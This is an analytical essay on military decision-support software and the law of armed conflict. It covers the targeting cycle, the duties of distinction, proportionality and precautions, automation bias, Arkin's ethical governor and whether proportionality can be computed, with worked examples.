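# Automated decision support for ethical and legal decisions in war, and the risk of over-reliance

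## What the systems do and what the law requires of their users

A military decision-support system is software that analyses information or recommends an action while a person makes the decision. Armed forces use such systems to sort intelligence, find targets, estimate how many civilians an attack would kill or injure, and propose ways of carrying it out. Suppose a commander has to decide whether aircraft may strike a building in a town. The system classifies the building as a command post with 91% confidence, estimates five civilian casualties and suggests using one small guided bomb after dark. The commander can approve the strike, refuse it or ask for more information. If the commander approves the strike and the building turns out to be a clinic, the law still holds people answerable for the attack, even though the system classified the building as a command post.

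The dispute over these tools comes down to three questions. Can they help a commander make more lawful and humane decisions than he or she would alone? Could they ever be good enough that a person could leave legal or moral questions to them? If they help but are not good enough for that, how much weight should a commander give an output that conflicts with what he or she sees or believes? The answers depend on what the software shows, when it shows it, and what the law requires of the user.

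### Software that advises

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates automated decision support to the 1970s, when early systems ran on intricate decision trees. Many systems still follow fixed rules. A program that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed gives the same answer every time, and anyone can check it. Newer systems learn from examples. Developers feed them pictures labelled "missile", and the software scores each new object by how closely it matches. This approach can handle problems for which nobody could write rules, but the user may not be able to tell why an object got a particular score. Arthur Holland Michel's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), commissioned by the International Committee of the Red Cross, treats that loss of understanding as one of the main differences between old and new systems.

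Autonomous weapons are, in principle, distinct from decision-support software. Once someone switches one on, it selects and attacks targets by itself, so a false identification can kill directly. A false identification from decision-support software does harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it, as Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*. They also show how easily a system can move between the two categories. For example, the US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which it engages without the operator.

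The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons, but not software that generates target recommendations or ranks courses of action. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, thinks this is a mistake. Its paper *AI Decision Support Systems* attributes the neglect of such software to a flawed assumption that advice leaves human judgement intact.

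When these systems are used for targeting, a wrong output can kill someone within minutes, but targeting is only one of their uses. *Beyond Targeting*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that software of this kind, such as the US military's Maven Smart System, could help with nearly any recurring decision that draws on large amounts of mixed data.

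### Facts, forecasts and verdicts

Blanchard and Bruun sort outputs by whether they describe, predict or recommend. A slightly different division is more useful for legal and moral purposes. An output can be a factual claim ("this is a vehicle"), a forecast ("five civilians are likely to be hurt") or a verdict ("this attack is lawful").

One message may contain a factual claim, a forecast and a verdict. The ICRC gives a sample output in which a system reports 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank posing a threat, and then advises a strike with long-range artillery. The identification of the vehicle as a tank is a factual claim. If the 85% is accurate, about fifteen of every hundred vehicles given that label at that confidence are something else. The judgment that the vehicle poses a threat is partly a forecast. The advice to strike is in effect a verdict on what the commander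 should do, even if the system considered only range, ammunition and the odds of a hit.

When a system labels a strike "lawful", the officer reading the label knows that a legal question has come up and can call a lawyer. Facts and forecasts can settle the same question without any sign that it has come up. If the screen shows a command post with no civilians in or near it, the commander has no civilian harm to weigh. If it shows a working clinic, the strike probably won't go ahead. A casualty estimate also largely determines the answer, because a commander who would accept five civilian casualties to destroy a headquarters might refuse at fifty.

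Such numbers depend on choices that people made earlier, such as whether the estimate covers only people near the blast or also patients who die because the strike cut the power to a hospital. Another choice is whether the model counts a man with a rifle as a fighter. He may be a policeman, and the ICRC lists people who carry weapons legitimately among those whom a biased output could endanger. The same study describes software that analyses telephone calls between suspected combatants. If one person receives far more calls than the rest, that may be evidence of a leading role, but it could also mean that the person has many friends or relatives. Calling that person a "leader" is an interpretation of the call count, but once it appears on a screen as a label, it looks as factual as the count itself.

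A tool that ranks targets also affects which ones the user looks at, as Blanchard and Bruun note, and a commander who chooses among three plans may never learn of a fourth that the software left out. Wood and colleagues add that the way an interface presents a recommendation may incline people to accept it. They base this partly on general research on framing, which finds that people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. Experiments are needed to establish how strongly this holds for trained officers.

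### Where software enters the targeting cycle

The decision about the building comes late in a long process. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US doctrine on targeting, divides the process into six phases, and NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2021) has nearly the same six. The phases overlap, and staff often return to an earlier one.

In the first phase, the commander sets the operation's objectives and gives guidance on which kinds of target matter and who may approve them. Staff then use ordinary software to search target databases and link the entries to the objectives. Blanchard and Bruun judged in 2025 that AI support for an operation's higher aims was still more aspiration than practice, though wargaming software may influence those aims indirectly.

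The second phase is target development. Analysts study the enemy's forces as a system, locate the building, describe what it does and decide how much it matters. Software now combines radar, video and intercepted messages, flags people whose daily movements resemble those of suspected fighters, and ranks the results by priority. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue from reports of Israeli practice since October 2023 that such systems have become part of how a force identifies, selects and nominates targets, and are more than neutral aids. In NATO's procedure, a validation board supported by a legal adviser must still confirm that the target is lawful and the sources for it are credible.

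Next, in capabilities analysis, staff match weapons to the target and estimate the collateral damage. This step produces the casualty figure on the commander's screen, which is only approximate. NATO defines a collateral damage estimate as an approximation of the potential inadvertent casualties and damage. Programs that model blast and fragments have long been used for this kind of work. The use of language models is newer. Blanchard and Bruun mention a US start-up that advertised a chatbot for choosing munitions, reportedly trained on material that included military doctrine and the law of war.

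The fourth phase is the commander's decision. In NATO, the approved list of priority targets amounts to a formal order to engage them. Optimisation software can help assign aircraft and weapons to these targets, a task with clear mathematical goals. In the next phase, mission planning and execution, crews find the target again, fix its position, track it and attack. Recognition and tracking software follows objects or alerts an operator when a particular person's phone reaches a particular place. In the last phase, combat assessment, software can help staff judge the damage and write the after-action report.

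Targeting may take months or minutes. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that planners already know about. Dynamic targeting deals with those that come up during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period. Planners then have much less time to answer the same questions. Speed is a large part of the software's appeal. The ICRC study cites an experiment in which a planning tool cut one planning process from 16 hours to 20 minutes.

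In some of the time saved, a person might have noticed a mistake. The ICRC describes a chain in which one system identifies a threat, a second plans the response and a third picks the weapon. An error by the first system can carry through to the last, and the one person who approves the package is unlikely to be able to check every part of it. According to US doctrine from 2018, no single tool automated the whole process. Each time engineers link two tools, they remove a point at which a person used to look at the output.

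### Three legal duties, and who owes them

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how parties fight, whatever technology they use. The rules on attack appear in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions and in customary law. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI names three rules that apply to every decision to use force: distinction, proportionality and precautions.

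Distinction means that forces may attack only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. A building counts as a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The last condition is difficult for software because a correct classification can become wrong within a day, even if the building itself hasn't changed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of a school, shop or museum, which becomes a military objective when enemy troops take up position inside and may stop being one when they leave. People's status can change too, since civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting and regain it when they stop.

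States also interpret the definition differently. The United States includes objects that help an enemy sustain the war, though it acknowledges that the treaty does not expressly mention them. A program that answered "lawful" would have to adopt a particular interpretation.

Proportionality applies once the target has passed that test. Even a command post may not be attacked if the foreseeable civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The system's estimate of five casualties addresses the harm. The advantage depends on how much losing this command post tonight would hurt the enemy, which in turn depends on the commander's plan. Neither estimate determines how much harm is excessive. Under Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine, people whom the enemy uses as human shields still count as civilians in this comparison, unless they take a direct part in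 hostilities.

The duty of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target and to reduce civilian harm, for instance through the choice of weapon or timing. They must warn civilians before a bombardment unless the attack depends on surprise, and they must call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful. Of the three duties, this one bears most directly on how the commander uses the system. The ICRC reads the law as requiring attackers to assess information from all available sources, and concludes that someone who relied solely on one system's output to decide that a building was a military objective would probably fall short. On that reading, the 91% on the commander's screen is a reason to check the drone video and the local reporting as well, and cannot replace them.

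All of these duties fall on the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack, and on the states or armed groups they fight for. Neither a legal adviser's opinion nor a program's output relieves the commander of those duties. NATO warns its staff in its doctrine that calling something a "target" does not make it lawful to engage, and that someone must make a legal assessment before any engagement.

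Zhou, a legal adviser at the ICRC, and Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, described in 2024 how a person can unintentionally fail to do what the law requires. The person launches an attack because the software proposed it, without assessing whether the attack is lawful. A human has formally approved the strike, but nobody has made the required legal assessment.

### Too much trust and too little

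Over-reliance means giving a system's output more weight than its accuracy in that situation justifies. Automation bias is the human tendency to over-rely on automated outputs. Blanchard and Bruun quote a definition that describes it as trusting those outputs above one's own critical thinking. It leads to commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting automated advice that should have been followed.

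A tool might label a vehicle on a dark road as a rocket launcher. The label may be right or wrong, and the officer on duty may follow or reject it.

| | Officer follows the label | Officer rejects the label |
|---|---|---|
| **Label is right** | The strike hits a launcher | The launcher escapes; algorithm aversion, if the label deserved trust |
| **Label is wrong** | The strike hits a water truck; commission error | The truck drives on; the officer has caught the mistake |

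An omission error could occur if the tool is also meant to warn when civilians come near. A bus turns onto the road, no warning appears, and the officer lets the strike go ahead although the bus is plainly visible on the video feed.

Calibrated reliance means following advice to the degree that its accuracy warrants. Suppose a system's "launcher" label is right for 95 of every 100 vehicles it marks in open desert, but only 60 of every 100 in a town. An officer who always follows the label will be wrong about 40 of every 100 labelled vehicles in town, while one who always rejects it will let 95 real launchers go for every 100 labels in the desert. A calibrated officer gives the label a lot of weight in the desert but treats it as a reason to look again in town.

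That officer will still be wrong sometimes, since even in the desert 5% of the labels are false, so one commission error does not prove automation bias. A correct decision proves little either, because an officer who approves everything is right whenever the software is. Over-reliance shows up as a pattern across many cases where the true answer is known, which is why experiments on it have to include wrong advice. Good calibration also does not satisfy the legal duty to take precautions, which calls for a second look at the vehicle if one is feasible, even when the label is 95% likely to be right.

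In practice, it is hard to know which accuracy figure applies. The enemy is trying to make launchers look like water trucks, which can quickly put the training data out of date. An officer who cannot tell whether the system is 95% or 60% accurate in tonight's conditions does not know how much to trust its label, and can only consult another source of information or wait, if the situation allows either. Zhou and Greipl expect over-reliance to be worst under pressure, when there is little time to cross-check, and the ICRC adds that people are especially prone to it when an output fits what they already expected.

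## The argument that software can improve ethical and legal decisions

The argument for using software in these decisions begins with human failure. It has three premises:

1. People in combat make legal and moral mistakes because they are afraid, angry, exhausted or overloaded with information.
2. Software does not get afraid, angry or tired, and it can check more information than a person can in the same time.
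3. Better-informed decisions harm fewer civilians.

If all three hold, commanders may use such software, and may even have a duty to use it when it is available. The best-known version of this argument comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who thinks machines could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though never perfectly. Arkin was writing mostly about robots that fire by themselves, and only some of his reasons apply to software that advises.

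### What soldiers reported in Iraq

Arkin's main evidence of human failure is a survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq, which the US Army Surgeon General's office reported in November 2006. It was the first survey in its series to ask about battlefield ethics, according to the U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards*. Arkin lists the findings in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. About 10% of respondents said they had mistreated non-combatants by unnecessarily hitting or kicking them or damaging property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. Very angry respondents were about twice as likely to behave unethically as calm ones. Despite ethics training, 28% of soldiers and 31% of marines had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond.

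Arkin concluded that it is unrealistic to expect normal people to keep to the laws of war in battle, even after training. Some evidence on that point soon came from an American division in Iraq, whose commanding general ordered ethics training for every soldier. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, compared surveys of one brigade from before and after the training. Leaders showed their subordinates clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* and discussed the ethical problems in them, for 60 to 90 minutes in all. The share of soldiers who admitted to needlessly damaging or destroying private property fell from 13.6% of 397 before the training to 5.0% of 421 afterwards. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36% to 59%.

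The study had no untrained brigade for comparison, and the soldiers reported their own conduct a few months after their leaders had told them what the right answers were. The amount and intensity of combat predicted misconduct better than anything else, so a quieter few months could explain part of the drop. Still, the result poses a problem for Arkin's argument, because if an hour or so of discussion cuts misconduct by even half as much as these figures suggest, it is a cheap alternative to software.

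These surveys also did not cover decisions made in a targeting headquarters. They linked anger and heavy combat to worse conduct among troops at close quarters, such as kicking a prisoner, which does not involve consulting software. That link makes it plausible that stress also harms the judgement of the officers who approve strikes. The finding most relevant to advisory software is probably the share of troops who did not know how to respond (28% and 31%), because they might have used an answer if they had been given one.

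### Which of Arkin's reasons apply to advice

Arkin gives six reasons why a robot might do better than a soldier. It does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure what it is looking at. It could carry sensors that are better than human eyes. It has no anger or fear. It can combine information from more sources, and do it faster. It can avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to bend new information to fit what they already believe. And in a mixed unit it could record and report violations by anyone, which might by itself make people behave better.

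Robots can be sacrificed, which is a strong reason to use them, but this reason does not apply to software that only advises a soldier. A soldier at a checkpoint who reads "probably civilian" on a screen may still die if the label is wrong. The software's lack of emotion helps only partly, because the person who decides what to do with the output can be as angry as before. The other reasons apply better to advisory software, because it can combine sensor data or record what a commander saw and ordered without having a weapon of its own.

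Arkin's example of scenario fulfilment is the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He thinks the crew neglected information that did not fit their fears, which supports relying more on the machine. The military ethicists French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, use the same disaster to support relying on it less. In their account, the ship's Aegis system misidentified the airliner as a fighter, and the eighteen people in the command crew deferred to the computer, none of them disagreeing although the aircraft was broadcasting civilian signals. Which interpretation is right depends on what the ship's consoles displayed.

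French and Lindsay also reply to Arkin that software does not escape human weakness, since humans build it. One of their cases is IBM's Watson for Oncology. For a lung cancer patient who seemed to be bleeding severely, it reportedly suggested a drug that carries a warning about fatal haemorrhage. Internal documents reportedly attributed the problem to training on hypothetical patients supplied by doctors at a single hospital. Software that advises on the laws of war could easily have the same problem, because real attacks with agreed verdicts are scarce and its builders would probably have to invent many of its training examples.

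French and Lindsay seem right that nobody should assume software does better than people, though they do not say it must do worse. Anyone who wants to field a tool has to show that officers who use it perform the task in question better than officers who don't.

### How the ethical governor tests an attack

Arkin's group built a prototype, called the "ethical governor", with money from the US Army Research Office. It sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the part that fires the weapon. It is named after the device that kept steam engines running within safe limits.

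Programmers first write each rule as a record. The record states whether the rule is a prohibition or an obligation, whether it comes from the laws of war or from the rules of engagement (the orders that tell a force when it may fire), what it means in plain English, and when it applies. The last part is a logical formula. For the ban on attacking cultural property the formula is:

*TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark*

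"Discriminated" means the system has identified the target as an enemy. The prohibition applies if both statements are true. Rules from the laws of war stay in a long-term store that nobody can change without two-key permission, and rules for a single mission go into a short-term store.

During the mission, the governor turns sensor readings, maps and orders into statements that are either true or false, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". It then checks these statements against the rules, prohibitions first. If F₁ to Fₘ are the prohibitions and O₁ to Oₙ the obligations, an attack passes only when

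(not F₁ and not F₂ and … and not Fₘ) and (O₁ or O₂ or … or Oₙ)

An obligation is an instruction from a human commander, for example that the robot must engage enemy convoys. The robot cannot attack if any prohibition applies or if there is no obligation.

If an attack passes this test, the program estimates the harm to civilians. It takes the weapon most likely to destroy the target and searches the positions from which the aircraft could release it. It discards any position from which the attack would break a prohibition, for instance because the blast would damage a hospital. For each remaining position, it estimates the damage to buildings and the casualties among civilians, enemy troops and friendly troops, and it keeps the position with the least total "carnage" (the design's term). Then it looks up whether the collateral damage is acceptable for a target of that importance.

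| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage the prototype allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

If the damage is too great, the program tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon is acceptable, it blocks the attack. The researchers made up the table's limits and the weapons' blast radii for the demonstration. It is harder to say whether any such table could express the law of proportionality.

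The governor cannot start an attack. When another component proposes one, the governor can allow it, change the weapon or the release position, or stop it. As long as the governor's information about the world is true, a fault can only leave a weapon unfired. But if the map omits a hospital, no prohibition applies and the governor lets the attack proceed.

The group tried the governor on a simulated unmanned aircraft. In one scenario the aircraft finds enemy fighters at a funeral, and the governor blocks the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In the other, a convoy has stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor finds a release position for a 500-pound bomb that spares both buildings, though the bomb may kill the people in the taxi.

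The funeral scenario re-enacts a real event from 2006, when the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban fighters at a funeral, so the simulation reproduced a decision that people had already reached without a governor. In both scenarios, the simulated aircraft had already identified its targets as enemies with confidence. Telling fighters from civilians is among the hardest tasks in war, and Arkin lists it among the "daunting problems remaining". In a 2017 collection for UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, he still placed the whole field in the very early stages of basic research and thought battlefield use was likely a decade or two away. Language models have since made it much easier for software to work with rules in ordinary English, but applying those rules still requires knowing who the targets are.

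### Advice for the operator

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe a companion program that uses the same rules to advise a person. This "responsibility advisor" takes an operator through five steps before a robot's mission:

1. The operator logs in with a name, a military ID number and the date of his or her latest training, which the program verifies.
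2. The operator picks a mission from a list that a superior has approved.
3. The program shows the mission's obligations one at a time, with related cases from the news, and the operator accepts each by clicking.
4. The program shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator accepts those too.
5. The operator types his or her name to take responsibility for the mission.

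The design also lets the operator overrule the robot during the mission. An operator who thinks the robot is about to make a mistake can stop it at once. Permitting an attack that the governor has blocked is much harder. The screen lists every rule that the attack appears to break, with an explanation, and the operator has to tick each one. Two people must then send separate authorisations, and the system reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wiser to leave out this kind of override.

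This lopsidedness is a sensible answer to over-reliance, because an operator who believes a wrong "yes" may kill civilians directly, whereas believing a wrong "no" lets a target go, which may lead to deaths on the operator's own side. Its weakness is that an operator who is used to warnings may come to treat their absence as clearance, which is how omission errors happen.

To test the advisor, an experimenter posed as a new user and worked through two missions, one based on the funeral and one on footage of an Apache helicopter pilot who received an order to kill a wounded man. The program displayed the relevant rules both times. The argument depends on whether people who use the advisor break fewer rules than people who don't, and Arkin and colleagues left that question to later experiments.

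### Collateral damage estimation

Armed forces already use a more modest aid before real strikes, the collateral damage estimate, which gives a commander a casualty figure. Staff enter the target's location and size, the type and use of surrounding buildings, the weapon, its fuse and the direction of attack, and the number of people likely to be nearby by day and night. The US method, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out in a 2009 instruction, has five levels, and the analyst stops at the first one that shows a low risk.

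| Level | What the analyst asks |
|---|---|
| 1 | Have staff positively identified the target, and are there civilians or protected buildings close enough for a weapon to reach? |
| 2 | Is the target large enough, and far enough from its neighbours, for a general class of weapon to be safe? |
| 3 | Which particular weapon would do the job with less risk? |
| 4 | Would another fuse, aim point or direction of attack reduce the remaining risk? |
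| 5 | How many civilians would the attack probably kill or injure? |

The method produces a risk level and, at level 5, a casualty estimate. If the estimate exceeds a limit that senior leaders have set for the operation, a higher commander makes the decision. The method leaves out secondary explosions, such as those from undetected ammunition in a basement, and cannot account for people who happen to be passing by.

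Arkin's governor uses a similar estimate but also applies a limit and blocks attacks that exceed it. Here, by contrast, the commander still makes the legal judgement. Whether a strike exceeds the casualty limit does not determine whether it is lawful.

Of the aids discussed so far, this one is by far the most likely to have influenced real decisions. It also gives staff a reason to change a weapon or an angle of attack before anyone has been hurt. But regular use does not prove that the numbers are accurate, or that commanders who see them kill fewer civilians. To establish that, someone would have to compare predicted with actual deaths across many strikes, including those where no investigator reached the site.

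### Software that raises options and objections

French and Lindsay reject software that decides for people, but they would welcome an "option generator" that lists several courses of action with the advantages and drawbacks of each, and that might also point out logical fallacies and untested assumptions. Their main example is the killing of 24 unarmed civilians by US Marines in Haditha, Iraq, in November 2005. A later analysis of one minute of the incident found that the marines, who had just lost a comrade to a bomb, missed visible signs that a civilian car was harmless, including that it rode too high to be full of explosives. French and Lindsay imagine a system that tells the marines that the car appears to be civilian and has no heavy load, or reminds them that their rules prohibit firing unless someone fires at them first.

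French and Lindsay support this with a variation on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people stopped following a harmful authority once someone else began to question it. Whether a machine's voice would have the same effect on marines in that state is a guess. French and Lindsay did not build or test their system.

They insist that the software must never offer only one course of action, because a single option would turn it into a voice of authority. Their own reminder seems to break this rule. Marines who are told that civilians are likely, that nobody is shooting and that the rules prohibit firing have been given only one option, to hold fire. The example is still persuasive, probably because the advice is restrictive, like that of Arkin's governor. A better rule might let software advise against an attack without offering alternatives, but require alternatives whenever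 it recommends one.

Time is another difficulty. US Army planning guidance lets a commander who is severely short of time develop just one plan. Software could produce four more in seconds, but the commander would still need time to read them. An option generator therefore seems more practical in a headquarters planning next week's operation than in a vehicle under fire.

In *An Ethically Assisted Future*, Robinson, a US Navy commander writing at the Naval War College, applies the idea to national strategy. Robinson forecasts an "Ethical Assistant" that would hold a model of a nation's professed values, built partly from machine learning and pooled expert opinion, and similar models for allies and adversaries. Before an operation, it would flag plans whose likely effects contradict the nation's values. During the operation, it would warn when missions drift from their purpose. Robinson also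 expects the process of building it to help, because officials would have to state which of their values come first.

The paper opens with a fictional disaster. In 2031 an American destroyer in the South China Sea meets about 60 fishing boats at night, while the admirals are watching a Chinese fleet a thousand miles away. The boats' lights blind the crew on the bridge, and an error in an encryption update cuts off the feeds from the ship's drones. The captain assumes an attack has begun and switches on the automated defences, which sink 37 boats and kill 753 people.

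Robinson uses the story to show how a force can lose sight of the values it exists to defend. An assistant might have warned planners that a lone ship in contested waters could do enormous harm. It is less clear how it could have helped the captain that night, because the ship had lost the information it needed through a software fault, and an assistant on the same network would have lacked that information too.

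### Information, speed and civilian harm

The premise that better-informed decisions harm fewer civilians is often paired with a claim about speed. In *Algorithms of war*, Stewart and Hinds (2023), respectively a military adviser and a legal adviser at the ICRC, treat the two separately and largely accept the point about information. Software that gathers and analyses data more widely could help commanders keep civilians safer, for example by finding public information online about who is still living in a besieged city. Engineers could also build tools for that purpose alone, such as ones that warn troops of civilians nearby or recognise the emblems on protected buildings and vehicles.

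They doubt that faster decisions help. Extra time lets a commander see and understand more and come up with alternatives, including not attacking. It also gives civilians a chance to take shelter or leave. On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, an American drone strike killed ten civilians. The general in charge of US forces in the region said afterwards that they had lacked the "luxury of time" to establish a pattern of life, which means watching a place long enough to learn who comes and goes. Software cannot speed that up, because people's movements have to happen before anyone can observe them. Older video would not have helped much either, since the Taliban takeover had just changed how everyone in the city was behaving.

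The case for speed is strongest when waiting is deadly. Nalin and Tripodi (2023), in *Future Warfare and Responsibility Management in the AI-based Military Decision-making Process*, give the example of an incoming missile, where a roughly right response in time leads to less damage than a perfect one that comes too late. Nalin, an Italian army officer, and Tripodi, who teaches ethics at the US Marine Corps University, expect every fraction of a second to count in future wars. Against this, French and Lindsay cite critics of the "OODA loop", a model of combat as a race to observe, orient, decide and act. Those critics say the model suits fights between aircraft but not fighting in cities, where a quick bad decision can be worse than a slow one. The two positions are compatible because a missile in flight leaves no time to investigate, while a parked car often does.

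Defenders of the software reasonably argue that it can speed up routine work and leave people more time for the final decision. Stewart and Hinds think this oversimplifies, because staff learn about a situation by planning for it, and a commander who receives a finished plan may understand the situation less well. People also may not spend the saved time on checking. A headquarters that cuts planning from 16 hours to 20 minutes, as in the experiment that the ICRC cites, could watch the target for the remaining 15 hours and 40 minutes, or it could plan 47 more attacks. Its orders and the number of targets its superiors expect will determine how it uses the time.

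None of these writers compares civilian deaths in strikes planned with and without such tools. The Kabul strike shows that rushed decisions can kill civilians, but one case is not enough to establish how often better information would have saved lives.

### When using the tool might become a duty

Existing law already provides part of an argument for a duty to use such software. Stewart and Hinds interpret the duty to verify targets as requiring the fullest use of available intelligence and surveillance. If a headquarters has a tool that reliably detects families inside buildings, a commander will have trouble explaining why they ordered a strike without checking it.

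Nalin and Tripodi go further and call for a catalogue that matches each AI system to the situations it suits. A commander who deliberately chose not to use the right system would be responsible for the consequences. If the commander chose the right system but it failed, and an investigation found no designer or programmer at fault, people should probably accept the outcome as unpredictable.

The first half of this proposal depends on the quality of the catalogue. A rating from tests in open desert would not oblige anyone to trust the system in a town. Nor could there be a duty to trust a prototype like the ethical governor, because its makers invented its limits and weapon data. The second half gives the commander too much protection. Under the duty of precautions, a commander who ignored drone video of children in the yard could not use as a defence that the right system had reported an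 empty building.

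## Can the legal rules of attack be computed?

Arkin's ethical governor decided whether civilian harm was acceptable by looking it up in a table of limits that its designers had made up. A program that applied the actual law of proportionality would need lawful limits, but the 1977 protocol gives no figures. It prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Much of the work of applying that test is still arithmetic, as a worked example shows.

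### Two strikes and a missing exchange rate

Suppose an enemy armoured column is advancing and the commander wants to delay it. There are two possible targets, a bridge at the edge of a village and a fuel depot beside some apartment blocks. (All the numbers here are invented.)

A program forecasts that striking the bridge has an 80% chance of killing two civilians and a 20% chance of killing 12, because a bus may be crossing. The expected number of deaths is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4. It forecasts that striking the depot is equally likely to kill 10 or 30 civilians, depending on whether the fire spreads, so the expected number is 20. The bridge strike has a 90% chance of delaying the column by 20 hours, and the depot strike has an 80% chance of delaying it by 60 hours.

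| | Bridge | Fuel depot |
|---|---|---|
| Expected civilian deaths | 4 | 20 |
| Expected delay | 18 hours | 48 hours |
| Deaths per hour of delay | 0.22 | 0.42 |

A program can estimate everything in this table, well or badly, and staff can later compare the estimates with what happened. To turn them into a verdict, the program also needs an exchange rate, *k*, which is the largest number of expected civilian deaths that one hour of delay can justify. If D is the expected deaths and A the expected hours of delay, the attack is excessive when

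D > *k* × A

If *k* is 0.2, both strikes are excessive. At 0.3 the bridge strike is lawful and the depot strike is not, and at 0.5 both are lawful. A program with perfect forecasts could give any of these answers, because the treaty does not set a value for *k*.

A single rate is also too simple, because the value of an hour's delay depends on the commander's plan. If reinforcements arrive after 24 hours, any delay beyond that is useless. The depot strike then gains about 19 useful hours and kills 20 people, while the bridge strike gains almost as many hours and kills four. If reinforcements arrive after 50 hours, the bridge strike may achieve nothing and the depot may be the only target worth attacking. Injuries and damage to civilian objects also count as harm under the treaty, so the program would need further rates to compare a death with an amputation or a wrecked water pump.

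Some comparisons do not need an exchange rate. When an attacker can choose between objectives that offer a similar military advantage, the 1977 protocol requires the choice that endangers civilians least. If both strikes would delay the column equally, a program could pick the bridge without knowing *k*. It could search hundreds of other options in the same way, but even the least harmful option can cause excessive civilian harm.

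Engineers might try to estimate *k* by fitting a model to thousands of past decisions to approve or refuse a strike. The model would reproduce the rate those commanders had applied, even if they had been too willing to accept civilian deaths. Court rulings would be a better guide, but very few deal with proportionality. Lawyers also judge these decisions by what a reasonable military commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. Two reasonable commanders can disagree about the depot, so a single value of *k* would be more exact than the law.

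### Starting from the answer

A program could still offer a verdict as advice, such as "depot strike: proportionate, 87%". One objection is that such advice changes how commanders reason, even if they remain free to reject it. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, a policy note for an international commission on military AI, Dorsey (2025) accepts that decision-support systems can help protect civilians. But she warns that they may reduce proportionality to a computation and displace the legal reasoning and ethical deliberation that the rule depends on.

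Without the recommendation, the commander has to work out what the delay is worth, who lives in the apartments and whether 20 deaths are too many. Once the system has recommended the strike, the commander is more likely to ask whether there is a good reason to disagree. If none comes to mind in the next few minutes, the strike goes ahead without the commander having had to justify killing 20 people.

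The 87% doesn't help much with finding one. In a system that learned from past cases, it measures roughly how closely this strike resembles earlier ones that people labelled proportionate, not how strong the case for this strike is. Even if the verdict is correct, the people who owe the legal duty may not have weighed anything. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that AI is having a similar effect on targeting law as a whole, including its less determinate parts. In the depot case, a debatable choice of *k* would appear on the screen as a fact about the strike.

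Defenders of such software can reply that commanders already work with numbers. They receive collateral damage estimates, and US forces have used a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needs a superior's approval. Commanders also start from an answer someone else has given them when a legal adviser tells them that a strike is lawful. Anyone who approves the depot strike as proportionate has implicitly accepted a rate of at least 0.42 deaths per hour. An investigator can't see that rate in a commander's head, but can read it in a program, compare it with the rates other units use, and change one input to see whether the verdict changes.

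The cut-off is weak support for automated verdicts because it only determines who decides. Suppose it is ten deaths. If the right *k* is 0.2, the bridge strike is unlawful even though it is below the cut-off, and if *k* is 0.5, the depot strike is lawful even though it is above. The precedent does support using software to forecast harm and refer dangerous strikes to more senior commanders. But Dorsey considers the cut-off an early example of the problem she describes. A commander who works under a limit of ten for long enough may come to feel that nine deaths need no justification.

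The point about inspection is better, but it holds only for models with an explicit exchange rate. A neural network trained on past approvals has no line of code that sets *k* to 0.3. The comparison with a legal adviser is also limited, because a commander can ask the adviser for reasons or mention that the school next to the depot has reopened, and the adviser can change the advice. A language model can now respond in a similar way, but its explanation may not describe how it produced its output.

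An explicit model might be more useful if, instead of giving a verdict, it calculated how much the military advantage would have to be worth to justify an attack. It could show that the depot strike is justified only if an hour of delay is worth at least 0.42 expected civilian deaths. The commander, who is responsible for the attack, would then have to decide whether it is. The figure could still mislead, because two decimal places make it look more certain than the forecasts it is based on. Experiments would be needed to find out whether commanders make better decisions with such a model.

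### Civilians who fight and soldiers who surrender

Distinction looks easier to compute, because a person either is or is not a lawful target at a given moment, and the rule does not require weighing civilian harm against military advantage. But Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, shows that the classification involves many separate steps.

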